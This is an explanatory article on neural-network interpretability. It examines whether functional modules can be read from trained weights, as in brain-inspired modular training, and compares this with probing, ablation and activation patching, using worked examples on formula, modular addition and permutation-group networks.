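# Can modules be read directly from trained network weights, and how does that compare with probing and intervention?

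## What would it mean to read a module from the weights?

A neural network is a computer program that produces its output by passing numbers through many simple units called neurons. Its designers choose how to arrange and train the neurons, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. Training determines those rules, which take the form of thousands or billions of numbers, and nobody knows beforehand what the rules will be. The field of mechanistic interpretability studies these internal workings to explain what a network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods.

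Researchers have long hoped that networks divide into modules, parts with separate jobs that could be studied one at a time. They can look for these parts in the trained weights, or they can run the network and observe or disturb what happens inside it.

### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network's neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph), one or more hidden layers transform it, and the output layer holds the answer. A hidden neuron multiplies the value of each neuron in the previous layer by a number called the weight of their connection, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A large positive weight makes the earlier neuron strongly increase the later one's sum, a negative weight makes it decrease the sum, and a weight of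 zero is equivalent to no connection.

The fixed function has to bend somewhere, because a stack of plain weighted sums would collapse into one weighted sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

For example, ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives the same definition in matrix form. A layer computes Ax + b from its input x, where the matrix A holds the weights and the vector b holds the constants, and then applies ReLU to each entry separately.

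Weights are fixed after training, whereas activations change with every input. A researcher can therefore inspect weights without choosing any inputs, but recording activations provides information only about the inputs they ran.

### Structural and functional modules

We can treat a network as a graph by drawing each neuron as a point and each connection as a line. A structural module is a group of neurons in this graph with strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest, so it is defined by the weights alone. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modules similarly, and adds that, to keep the problem tractable, most researchers ignore the direction in which signals travel.

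A functional module is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable piece of the task and that a researcher can disrupt without disrupting the others. Some people use the term more broadly. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) takes four properties from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of modules: a module does only part of the overall job, it works only on certain kinds of input, damage to it leaves other modules working, and it has limited access to information held elsewhere. The property about damage can be tested most directly by experiment.

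A structural module need not be a functional one. The structural definition requires only that connections between groups be weak or few, and a few connections can matter a great deal. If a task depends on one group passing a single yes-or-no fact to the other, one connection may be enough to carry it. Two large groups of neurons could also have the same inputs and outputs but no connections to each other. Training could still leave each group doing half of every task, so removing either one would hurt performance on all of them.

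In an early version of their study *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built small networks in two halves and varied the number of connections between the halves. They found that a network could have moderately high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity.

The entailment also fails in the other direction. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) trained recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activations back into themselves at each time step, on twenty simple cognitive tasks. Under ordinary training, the neurons formed functional clusters, but neurons in the same cluster were no closer together than expected by chance. I would be cautious about relying on this result, because it concerns neurons' positions, and a neuron's position within its layer is arbitrary in an ordinary network. The paper's argument for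 caring about structure seems stronger. Functional clusters may reflect correlations in the inputs and may vanish when those correlations change, while a group held together by strong connections remains in place for later tasks.

### How researchers test what a part does

Three methods come up again and again as alternatives to inspecting the weights.

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from a network's activations. If the probe predicts well, the information is present in the activations, although the network may never use it.

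Ablation means removing a part of a network, or fixing its activation at zero or at its average, and measuring how the output changes. If performance on a task falls, the network depended on that part, at least for the inputs tried.

Activation patching means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, then letting the second run continue. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first input, the copied activation carried information that the network uses.

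Ablation and patching are both interventions, in which the researcher changes something inside the network and observes what follows, whereas probing by itself changes nothing. These terms are used somewhat loosely. For example, Barez and colleagues treat replacement by zero or by an average as a type of activation patching.

A single ablation is weak evidence of a module. If removing part A ruins task A but leaves task B intact, task B might just be easier and survive any damage of that size. A stricter test, double dissociation, comes from the study of brain injuries. It requires that removing part A harms only task A and that removing part B harms only task B. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, give the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.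 Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the "gold standard" for establishing modularity in neuroscience and use it to test artificial networks.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to large language models. It picks out the 0.1% of neurons that matter most for one task, ablates them while the model performs a different task, and measures the drop in accuracy. A large drop suggests that the two tasks share neurons.

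Double dissociation is the strictest test in common use, but it does not prove that a module exists. According to *Systemic neuropsychology*, a substantial literature shows that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks that have no separable components in any strong sense. Ramminger and colleagues also object that the clinical evidence comes from injuries that no experimenter assigned. The first problem still applies to artificial networks, but the second mostly disappears because the researcher decides what to damage, can restore it exactly, and can repeat the test on as many inputs as they like.

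Reading a module also requires deciding whether its parts are single neurons or directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and concentrated on two that have nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and others used a softened version of ReLU. In the tanh networks, most neurons contributed to both tasks, and ablating the neurons that looked most specialised gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. When the researchers searched for directions and removed those instead, the score rose to 0.37 using only rotations of the activations and to 0.47 using a wider class of linear transformations. In the networks with the softened ReLU, groups of single neurons already scored 0.59.

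So a network can have functional modules that don't correspond to any set of neurons. This makes modules harder to visualize, because a drawing with one point per neuron can show groups of neurons but can't directly show a direction spread across all of them.

### The claim of 2023, and three ways of reading weights

The claim at issue comes from Liu, Gan and Tegmark's *Seeing Is Believing* (2023). They trained small networks with a penalty on long connections, so that groups of connected neurons would stand out in a drawing. They wrote that seeing modules "with the naked eye" can complement "probes, interventions or staring at all weights".

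Liu and colleagues presented looking at the weights as a complement to other methods, not a replacement. In their own experiments, after seeing three groups in one network, they knocked the groups out one at a time to learn how they worked together. A drawing of the network can save effort by suggesting which neurons to ablate first, even if some of its suggestions are wrong. For it to replace other methods, the groups visible in the weights would have to reliably match the parts with separate functions. In the abstract of the journal version, Liu and colleagues left out the sentence about complementing other methods and called the modules "readily identifiable by the naked eye", which describes how easy the modules are to find but leaves open what they do.

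People use "reading the weights" for at least three different activities, and success at one of them does not carry over to the others.

The simplest way to read a module from the weights is to look at a drawing of them. Liu and colleagues draw a "connectivity graph", in which each weight is a line between two neurons, blue if positive and red if negative. The line's thickness is proportional to the weight's absolute value divided by the largest absolute value in its layer. They draw every weight, so the graph looks sparse only because the eye cannot pick out very thin lines. A person then guesses from the drawing which neurons belong together.

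A clustering algorithm makes the same sort of guess without anyone having to inspect the network by eye. It searches the table of weights for a way to divide the neurons into groups that keeps as much connection as possible inside the groups. A widely used score for such a division, Q, compares the share of connections that fall inside groups with the share that would fall there if the same connections were shuffled at random. For two groups of equal size, Q can be at most 1/2. Clustering works on networks too tangled to draw, and people can check each other's results by running the same procedure with the same settings. But nobody knows in advance how many groups to look for or how large they should be, and the output is a list of neurons with no explanation of what they compute.

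The most demanding kind of reading is to derive the computation from the numbers. One of the networks that Liu and colleagues trained had to square a number as part of its task, and they worked out from its weights that it did so by the approximation

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

for x between −1 and 1, where σ(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. Anyone can check a result of this kind. At x = 1 the right-hand side comes to about 0.98, and at x = −1 to about 0.83, so this part of the network squares positive numbers well and negative ones rather roughly. Neither a drawing nor a clustering would reveal that. The price is labour, which grows quickly with the number of weights that matter.

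In the 2023 claim, "staring at all weights" presumably means something like reading through the numbers themselves. The proposal was that a good drawing could spare people some of that work.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A tiny example makes it possible to try all of these methods side by side. Call it the absolute-value network. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and returns their absolute values, that is, the same numbers without their signs. It rests on an identity that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses for a similar purpose:

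|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Whichever sign x has, one of the two terms equals its size and the other is zero. The network has four hidden neurons,

a = ReLU(x1), b = ReLU(−x1), c = ReLU(x2), d = ReLU(−x2),

and two outputs,

y1 = a + b = |x1|, y2 = c + d = |x2|.

For example, if x1 = 3 and x2 = −2, the activations are a = 3, b = 0, c = 0 and d = 2, and the outputs are 3 and 2. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such an arrangement as a separate circuit, with two ReLUs for each quantity, one per sign. The weights in this example come from the identity, not from training, and a trained network might not learn the same arrangement.

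The network has sixteen weights, eight from the two inputs to the four hidden neurons and eight from the hidden neurons to the two outputs. Eight are zero, six are +1, and two are −1 (from x1 to b and from x2 to d). A connectivity graph of the network therefore has eight lines of equal thickness, six blue and two red. These lines form two disconnected pieces, one containing x1, a, b and y1 and the other containing x2, c, d and y2.

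Clustering finds the same two pieces. Each piece contains half of the connections and none run between them, so Q is 1/2, the maximum for two groups, and splitting either piece further lowers the score. Derivation is just as quick, since summing the weighted terms for y1 gives ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1), which equals |x1|.

We test function by ablating each pair of hidden neurons in turn. The results below use the same inputs, 3 and −2.

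| Neurons held at zero | y1 (correct value 3) | y2 (correct value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 |
| a and b | 0 | 2 |
| c and d | 3 | 0 |

Removing a and b eliminates the first output and leaves the second unchanged, and removing c and d does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, and it holds beyond these particular inputs. Without a and b, y1 is zero for every x1, while y2 is still exactly |x2|.

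Inspecting the weights and testing the network give the same answer in this case because no path leads from a or b to y2, or from c or d to y1, so a change on one side cannot affect the output on the other. This depends on the missing connections having weights of exactly zero, and on each piece having its own input and output.

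## How can a network be trained so that its modules show?

The two halves of the absolute-value network are easy to see only because of how its hidden neurons are ordered. If they run a, b, c, d from left to right, the lines from x1 stay on the left and the lines from x2 stay on the right. If they run a, c, b, d, some of the lines cross, even though the weights and outputs are unchanged. Four neurons can be sorted by eye, but a layer of twenty has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and ordinary training does not favour those that keep each module's neurons together.

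### Why ordinary networks look tangled

Suppose that hidden neuron j has incoming weights w_j, a constant b_j and outgoing weights v_j. If x stands for the values in the previous layer and σ for the fixed function, the hidden layer as a whole passes on the total

Σ_j v_j σ(w_j · x + b_j).

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, does not change the network's output, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this permutation symmetry, and *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits Hecht-Nielsen with observing it in 1990.

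The usual penalties on weights have the same symmetry, because reordering the neurons doesn't change them. Researchers often discourage large weights during training by adding to the loss the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 penalty) or of their squares (the L2 penalty). Liu and colleagues conjecture that this symmetry is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. In a brain, a long connection takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal, so a neuron's position matters.

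The symmetry can't be the whole explanation. The modularity score Q doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, so a network whose modules were hidden only by that order would still score well. In the journal version of their paper, Liu and colleagues computed Q for ordinarily trained networks on eight tasks and got values from 0.07 to 0.29, well below the values that other training produced on the same tasks. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) also reports that standard training tends not to find modular solutions, even when the task itself has separate parts. So a method for making modules visible has to change the weights until the neurons form groups and place the neurons so that a person can see those groups.

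### Charging for connections

Penalising connections to make a network's modules show is an idea from biology. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether such a penalty could explain why living things are modular. They simulated evolution in populations of 1,000 small networks, in which better networks left more offspring and each offspring had random mutations. Each network took an eight-pixel "retina" as input and had to output whether there was an object on both the left and right sides. In half of the runs, selection depended only on correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured a low "connection cost", the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the neurons placed to minimise that sum.

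After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The best division of the network put the left and right pixels in different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The networks with the cost also gave more correct answers, with a median of 100% against 98%. Clune and colleagues suggest this was because those networks had fewer connections to get right. A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), found that a connection cost also produces networks whose larger modules are made of smaller ones.

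In one control experiment, Clune and colleagues penalized the number of connections and ignored their length. The results were much the same, which suggests that having few connections matters more than having short ones. In another, they used a task with no separate parts, in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. Penalizing connections raised modularity there too, though by less. A penalty can therefore produce modules that do not correspond to any division in the task.

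Evolution by random mutation is much too slow for networks of useful size. Modern networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. There was already some reason to doubt that a connection cost would work as well with learning as with evolution. Clune and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Jacobs and Jordan in which a bias towards short connections made learning networks more modular, but a later study did not get the same result with other learning algorithms. Liu and colleagues, who call their method brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), claim only to be the first to combine the idea with gradient descent for interpretability.

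### Placing the neurons and pricing the weights

BIMT begins by giving every neuron a position. In the simplest version the network lies on a flat plane, with each layer as a row of evenly spaced neurons and a vertical distance y* between one row and the next. The length of a connection is

d = A|x − x′| + y*,

where x and x′ are the horizontal positions of the two neurons, running from 0 to 1, and A sets how much sideways distance counts. (The formulas in the 2023 preprint multiply by A twice, once in the positions and again in the length. The journal version does so once, and gives the same lengths as the formula here.)

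The next step changes what training tries to minimise. Normally this is the prediction loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Liu and colleagues add the cost of the connections:

total loss = prediction loss + λ(Σ d|w| + Σ y*|b|)

The first sum covers every weight w, the second covers every constant b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A constant belongs to a single neuron and spans no sideways distance, so it is penalized as much as a vertical connection with the same value.

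Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y* = 0.1 to fit formulas. With these settings, a weight of 0.5 that runs straight up has length 0.1 and adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the penalty. The same weight running across the full width of the network has length 2.1 and adds 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05, or 21 times as much. For several other tasks they set y* to 0.5, which reduces the ratio to 5.

It follows that a connection survives only if it earns its price. When training settles, any weight that is not zero must satisfy

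|slope of the prediction loss with respect to w| = λd.

If the slope is smaller than that, shrinking the weight lowers the connection penalty more than it raises the prediction loss, so gradient descent keeps shrinking it. With λ at 0.01, a vertical connection has to reduce the prediction loss at a rate of 0.001 per unit of weight to persist, while a full-width connection has to reduce it at a rate of 0.021. Useful long connections can still persist, but training strongly favors short connections that do the same job.

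If A is zero, all connections have the same length and the penalty is an L1 penalty. This makes networks sparse, meaning most of their weights are close to zero, but the penalty doesn't depend on which weights those are.

The strength of the penalty, λ, changes during training. For the formula tasks, Liu and colleagues set it to 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 for the last 5,000. Presumably the network needs a weak penalty at the start to learn the task, and weakening the penalty again at the end lets the remaining weights recover some accuracy.

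One objection to L1 is that it penalizes two weights of 0.5 exactly as much as a single weight of 1, so merging them does not directly reduce the penalty. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) replaces |w| with log(|w| + 1), which gives the two smaller weights a larger total penalty than the single weight (0.81 against 0.69), and similarly scales the penalty by distance.

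### Moving neurons that are in the wrong place

Gradient descent can shrink a long connection but cannot move a neuron. If a useful neuron starts out on the wrong side of the network, its function can only shift gradually to another neuron elsewhere. The network may perform worse throughout the shift, so training can get stuck with the long connections still in place.

BIMT gets around this by directly swapping the positions of two neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. Because of permutation symmetry, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the connection cost may fall.

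For example, the absolute-value network can have x1 and y1 at position 0, x2 and y2 at position 1, and its four hidden neurons at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, again with A = 2 and y* = 0.1. With the neurons in the order a, c, b, d, the distance-weighted penalty on the eight connections totals about 6.13. Swapping b and c reduces it to about 3.47. The L1 penalty is 8 in both orders, so L1 training would not favor either one.

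Trying every order would take far too long in a larger network, so Liu and colleagues concentrate on the neurons that matter most. They score each neuron by adding up the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights:

s = Σ|incoming weights| + Σ|outgoing weights|

They then take the k neurons with the highest scores in each layer. They test swapping each one with every other neuron in its layer and make the swap that lowers the connection cost the most, if any does. They use k = 6 for the formula tasks and k = 30 for several larger networks. The search runs once every 200 training steps, or about 100 times in a run of 20,000 steps. Inputs and outputs can also be swapped, except for image pixels, because their arrangement already has meaning.

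Layer-by-layer swapping is a fairly crude search. Suppose two modules run side by side up a deep network and change places halfway. Swapping neurons in one layer may only move the crossing up or down a layer, and removing it would take coordinated swaps in all the layers above. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't solve global problems of this kind. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also found that swaps raised memory use by almost half and greatly lengthened training.

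Some later methods let neurons move continuously instead. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) gives each neuron a learned position and scores each possible connection as R² − (distance)², so neurons connect only if they lie within a radius R of each other. The prediction loss moves the neurons together or apart during training. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) also learns the positions. Modularity kept rising with the strength of the penalty in its networks that were penalized for distance, whereas in the other networks it seemed to peak under a weaker penalty.

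Swapping is harder in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its attention heads work in parallel to bring in information from other positions in the text. A neuron in a head can swap only with another in the same head, although two whole heads in the same layer can also swap. Many layers also read from and add to a shared set of values, so they must all keep those values in the same order. Liu and colleagues removed a standard step that rescales these values because it worked against sparsity. Removing it caused no problems in a two-layer transformer, but they left open how to handle the step properly.

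### Drawing the result

After training, the neurons' positions from the last round of swaps serve as the layout of the connectivity graph, so related neurons should already be near each other. For images, the layers are square grids stacked in three dimensions.

Line thickness is relative to the largest weight in each layer, so comparing thicknesses between layers is misleading. A weight of 0.1 gets a line half as thick as the layer's thickest if the largest weight is 0.2, but only a fiftieth as thick if it is 5. A single very large weight can also make the other lines in its layer too thin to see.

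A blank space in the drawing may also hide a connection whose line is too thin to see, so how sparse a network looks depends partly on the size and quality of the picture. Soligo and colleagues come closer to the exact zeros of the absolute-value network by deleting weights smaller than 1% of the largest in their layer, so a missing line in their drawings does mean a missing connection. After the deletion, they continue training without the penalty so that the network can adjust to the deletions.

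### Which ingredients matter?

To see what each part of BIMT contributes, Liu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on one small task in five different ways. From four inputs, the network had to compute

y1 = x1x4 + x2x3 and y2 = x1x4 − x2x3.

| Training | What Liu and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| No penalty | lowest loss of the networks they compare in words, but a dense tangle |
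| L1 | fairly sparse, but not modular |
| L1 + distance | reasonably interpretable |
| L1 + swaps | reasonably interpretable |
| L1 + distance + swaps (BIMT) | simplest drawing, with two clear parallel modules |

Swapping neurons changes neither the prediction loss nor the L1 penalty, so the network in the row for L1 with swaps should be much the same as the one trained with L1 alone, apart from the order of its neurons and details of the training algorithm. If it's easier to read, then the L1 network was hard to read partly because of how its neurons were ordered.

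However, the comparison is weak evidence for the full BIMT method, because it covers one easy task and Liu and colleagues judged the drawings by eye. They also tested how many weights they could delete from each network before its loss rose, and L1 with distance did as well as BIMT. Swapping seems to have improved the drawing more than the sparsity.

Soligo and colleagues tested the approach on a different kind of problem. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train small networks to steer an agent around a grid. Combining distance and swaps again gave the most modular networks, and removing either one made the result worse.

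The Q scores in the journal version help to separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of distance, because Q does not depend on where the neurons are. On one formula task, the average score was 0.21 with no penalty, 0.51 with L1 and 0.58 with BIMT. Most of the improvement came from L1, much as Clune and colleagues found that counting connections worked about as well as measuring their length. But on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the scores were 0.07, 0.10 and 0.24. Most of that improvement came from the distance penalty, which changed the weights themselves and not just how the network looks when drawn.

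### What does it cost in performance?

Liu and colleagues say that BIMT makes networks interpretable with "no or modest" drops in performance. In the preprint, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on MNIST and stayed at 100% on three other classification tasks. But on two formulas, the loss was about 8 and 11 times higher.

The journal version reports averages over five runs and adds a comparison with L1. The table leaves out the three tasks on which every method reached 100%.

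| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (a): two independent outputs, loss | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 |
| Formula (b): running sums of squares, loss | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 |
| Formula (c): distance between two points, loss | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 |
| Linear regression by a small transformer, loss | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| MNIST, accuracy | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

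"Modest" is fair for MNIST. Even the larger drop in the preprint amounts to about five more mistakes per thousand digits, and the drop in the journal version is no bigger than the variation between runs. The word is also reasonable for formula (a), where the loss rose by about 40%.

A sevenfold or elevenfold increase is hard to call modest, although the absolute errors remain small. The loss is an average squared error, so its square root gives a typical error. For formula (c), the typical error grew from about 0.01 to about 0.04, on a quantity that ranges from 0 to 2.8. That would be accurate enough for seeing how the formula is put together, but not for making precise predictions. The journal version is a little more cautious in places. Its caption for the five-way comparison describes the sacrifice in loss as "moderate", where the preprint had "small".

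The three perfect scores are weak evidence that BIMT can be used without hurting performance. A network's confidence in its answers can fall while all of them remain correct, so accuracy on an easy task may not reveal any harm. In reinforcement learning, which is harder, Soligo and colleagues found that the agent's success rate dropped moderately as they strengthened the penalty.

On formulas (b) and (c), most of the increase in loss came from favoring short connections rather than from sparsity. L1 alone raised the loss only slightly, while BIMT's loss was about seven times that of L1. On the task in the five-way comparison, though, BIMT had a lower loss than L1 alone, so favoring short connections doesn't always raise the loss. The effect seems to depend on whether the task suits a network with few long connections, which a researcher may not know before training one.

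## What did looking at those networks establish?

Liu and colleagues trained BIMT networks on eight small tasks and explained each network partly from its drawing. For most networks, they also plotted activations, removed parts or derived formulas from the weights, so readers can distinguish what was visible in the drawings from what needed another test.

### Formulas with known parts

The formula tasks are the easiest to judge, because the formula itself suggests what parts a sensible solution would have. In formula (a), the network takes four inputs and computes

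y1 = x2² + sin(πx4) and y2 = (x1 + x3)³.

Neither output needs the other's inputs, and the drawing of the trained network has two separate parts, one linking x2 and x4 to y1 and the other linking x1 and x3 to y2. Any accurate network would make y1 nearly independent of x1, however its neurons were connected, so a researcher could learn this from the outputs alone. The drawing also shows that different neurons do the two calculations. As in the absolute-value network, this is strong evidence of separate functions, unless some connecting lines are too thin to see.

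The drawing does not reveal what either part calculates. Liu and colleagues worked that out from the weights, and their formulas contain details that no drawing would. For example, the expression they recovered for sin(πx) is

−2.27x + 1.72σ(−0.91σ(−3.24x + 1.54) + 2.63) − 2.10.

This part of the network is accurate in the middle of the range and inaccurate at the ends. At x = 0.5 it gives 1.05, where the correct value is 1, and at x = 1 it gives 0.30, where the correct value is 0.

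Formula (b) asks for three running totals: x1², x1² + x2² and x1² + x2² + x3². An efficient network would compute each square once and reuse it. One hidden layer of the BIMT network has exactly three active neurons, which suggests this kind of sharing, but it took another derivation to show that they hold the squares:

x² ≈ 0.35σ(1.41σ(2.64x) + 1.99σ(−1.80x + 0.05)).

One inner neuron responds mainly to positive x and the other mainly to negative x, much like a and b in the absolute-value network. The result is 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.97 at x = −1, whereas the network for formula (a) squared negative numbers much less accurately. Labelling both parts "squaring module" would hide this difference.

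In formula (c), the network computes the distance

y = √I, where I = (x1 − x2)² + (x3 − x4)².

The drawing shows that one of the network's hidden layers has a single active neuron, so that neuron's value must determine y. It doesn't show whether the neuron holds I, the distance itself, or another quantity from which the later layers can recover the distance. Liu and colleagues identified the quantity by plotting the neuron's activations, which closely tracked I, and by checking that the output followed the square root of the neuron's value.

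Liu and colleagues used a drawing in a similar way on a simple classification task, in which the network separates two interleaved crescents of points. Only six hidden neurons remained useful after training. With so few connections left, they could set each important weight to zero in turn and plot how the boundary between the classes moved. Every removal caused some misclassifications. This is probably the best example of how the drawing complements intervention, since testing every weight in a dense network would take much longer and the results would be harder to read.

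### Three branches for clock arithmetic

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. Liu and colleagues used a limit of 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Their network represents each number with 32 learned values, called its embedding, and picks one of 59 possible answers.

The drawing looks like a tree with three branches, A, B and C. Liu and colleagues plotted the embedding values that feed each branch and found circles for A and B and a three-dimensional bow tie for C. Plotting these values is also a way of reading weights, because they are fixed after training. Earlier researchers had found such circles only after statistical processing, but in the BIMT network the circles lined up with individual neurons, probably because the penalty also applied to the embeddings.

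None of this shows how the branches work together, including whether each solves the whole problem or one contributes nothing. To test this, Liu and colleagues knocked out one branch at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C. Random guessing would score about 1.7%.

They concluded that the branches cooperate, "similar to majority voting for error correction". The branches clearly do cooperate, but the comparison with error correction doesn't fit the numbers. Error correction depends on redundancy. If three voters all have the right answer, removing one leaves two that still agree, but removing any one branch here made most answers wrong.

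In fact, the figures rule out a literal majority vote. For three voters to get every question right by majority, at least two must be right each time. So for every question there is at least one branch whose removal leaves two correct voters, and the network should still answer that question correctly without it. The three accuracies after removal should therefore add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 78.25%. (This assumes that knocking out a branch removes its vote and disturbs nothing else.)

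A better explanation is that the branches give graded scores, which the network adds together. Suppose a branch scores each candidate answer j by

cos(2πk(x + y − j)/59),

where x and y are the numbers to add and the frequency k sets how the numbers are arranged around the circle. The correct answer scores 1. With k = 1, the nearest wrong answers score 0.994, so the correct answer leads by less than 0.006 and a small error could overturn it. If a second branch adds its scores with k = 8, the lead grows to about 0.32, because numbers that are close together on one circle are usually further apart on the other. Removing either branch would then do a lot of damage even though neither is a spare.

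This calculation is idealised, and Liu and colleagues did not derive what their own branches compute, but there is good evidence that other networks add numbers this way. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron's weights followed a wave of a single frequency. Each neuron contributed to the scores a signal that peaked at the correct answer, plus noise that depended on where its wave started. The researchers proved that, in an idealised version of the network, most of the noise cancels when the contributions are added. False peaks remain at 2x and 2y, each half as high as the true one.

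He and colleagues also call this "majority voting", so the disagreement is partly about words. The difference matters when predicting the effects of damage, because spare voters, unlike partial scores, protect a network from it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured this kind of dependence in networks that add modulo 31. With only their strongest frequencies kept, the networks needed an average of 6.7 to recover 95% of their full accuracy after standard training, and 9.3 after training with a different learning rule.

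Liu and colleagues also cite, as evidence for voting, that networks trained from other starting weights usually had an odd number of modules. An odd number of voters prevents ties when each voter picks one of two options, but it is much less relevant to adding graded scores for 59 options.

The three branches are clearly structural modules, but the knock-outs do not establish that they are functional ones. Every removal harmed the only task, so there is no double dissociation. If the branches do add scores from different circles, they have similar jobs, and it may be most useful to describe what they do together.

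### Nine neurons for the permutations of four objects

The gap between what a drawing suggested and what it proved is clearest for the network trained on the permutation group S4, the 24 ways of rearranging four objects. Given two rearrangements, the network has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other.

Mathematicians often study such groups through representations, which assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. One representation of S4 uses the 3×3 matrices that describe the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had argued that networks trained on such groups look up the matrices for the two inputs and multiply them.

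The BIMT network used only nine embedding neurons, the same as the number of entries in a 3×3 matrix. Liu and colleagues described this as "exactly agreeing" with the representation theory argument. The network also had the highest modularity score of any in the journal version, with an average Q of 0.63.

The nine neurons cannot match the nine matrix entries, because one of them, neuron 22, is +1 for even rearrangements (those produced by an even number of swaps) and −1 for odd ones. This sign is a separate representation that assigns each rearrangement a single number. A standard theorem about representations implies that no weighted sum of the nine matrix entries can reproduce it, so at most eight neurons are left to hold the nine entries.

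Liu and colleagues tested the match directly in their appendix. They looked for the linear transformation that came closest to turning the matrix entries into the network's embedding, and measured the error as

(sum of squared differences) / (sum of squared embedding values).

A value of 0 would mean that the embedding was a linear transformation of the 3×3 representation. The smallest value they found was 0.56, so by this measure the representation left more than half of the embedding unexplained. They concluded that the embedding is not a linear transformation of the representation.

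The fit gave the same value for 100 random seeds, but these appear to be 100 restarts of the fitting procedure on one embedding, not 100 separate networks. The restarts should agree anyway, because the fit reduces to ordinary least squares, which has only one minimum value. Besides the main linear transformation, the fit allowed a change of coordinates for the matrices, but that is also a linear transformation and adds nothing to the first.

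The embedding values are more informative than the number of neurons. Apart from the sign neuron, each active neuron is close to +1 or −1 for some rearrangements and zero for the rest. Liu and colleagues noted that these sets of rearrangements correspond to subgroups or cosets. A subgroup is a set of rearrangements in which combining any two members gives a member of the set. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset. For example, all the rearrangements that move the first object to the last position form a coset.

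In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a competing explanation based on cosets. They trained ordinary networks, with the same design as in *A Toy Model of Universality*, on the larger groups S5 and S6. Over 99% of hidden neurons responded more uniformly within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group. The researchers found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign, which is a single number. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value in the trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the coset explanation predicts but the matrix explanation does not.

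Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both explanations are incomplete. They argue that each neuron uses a representation only through the way the representation rearranges a small set of vectors. They plotted one such set directly from the weights of an S4 network, and the vectors formed a tetrahedron. They tested their account by using it to compute guaranteed lower limits on accuracy without trying every input. The guaranteed accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100.

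Their account also weakens the argument from counting. S5 has two representations by 4×4 matrices, each with sixteen entries. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 hidden neurons for one and 100 for the other. These counts aren't directly comparable with the nine neurons in the BIMT network, which are in its embedding, but there is clearly no general rule that a network needs one neuron per matrix entry.

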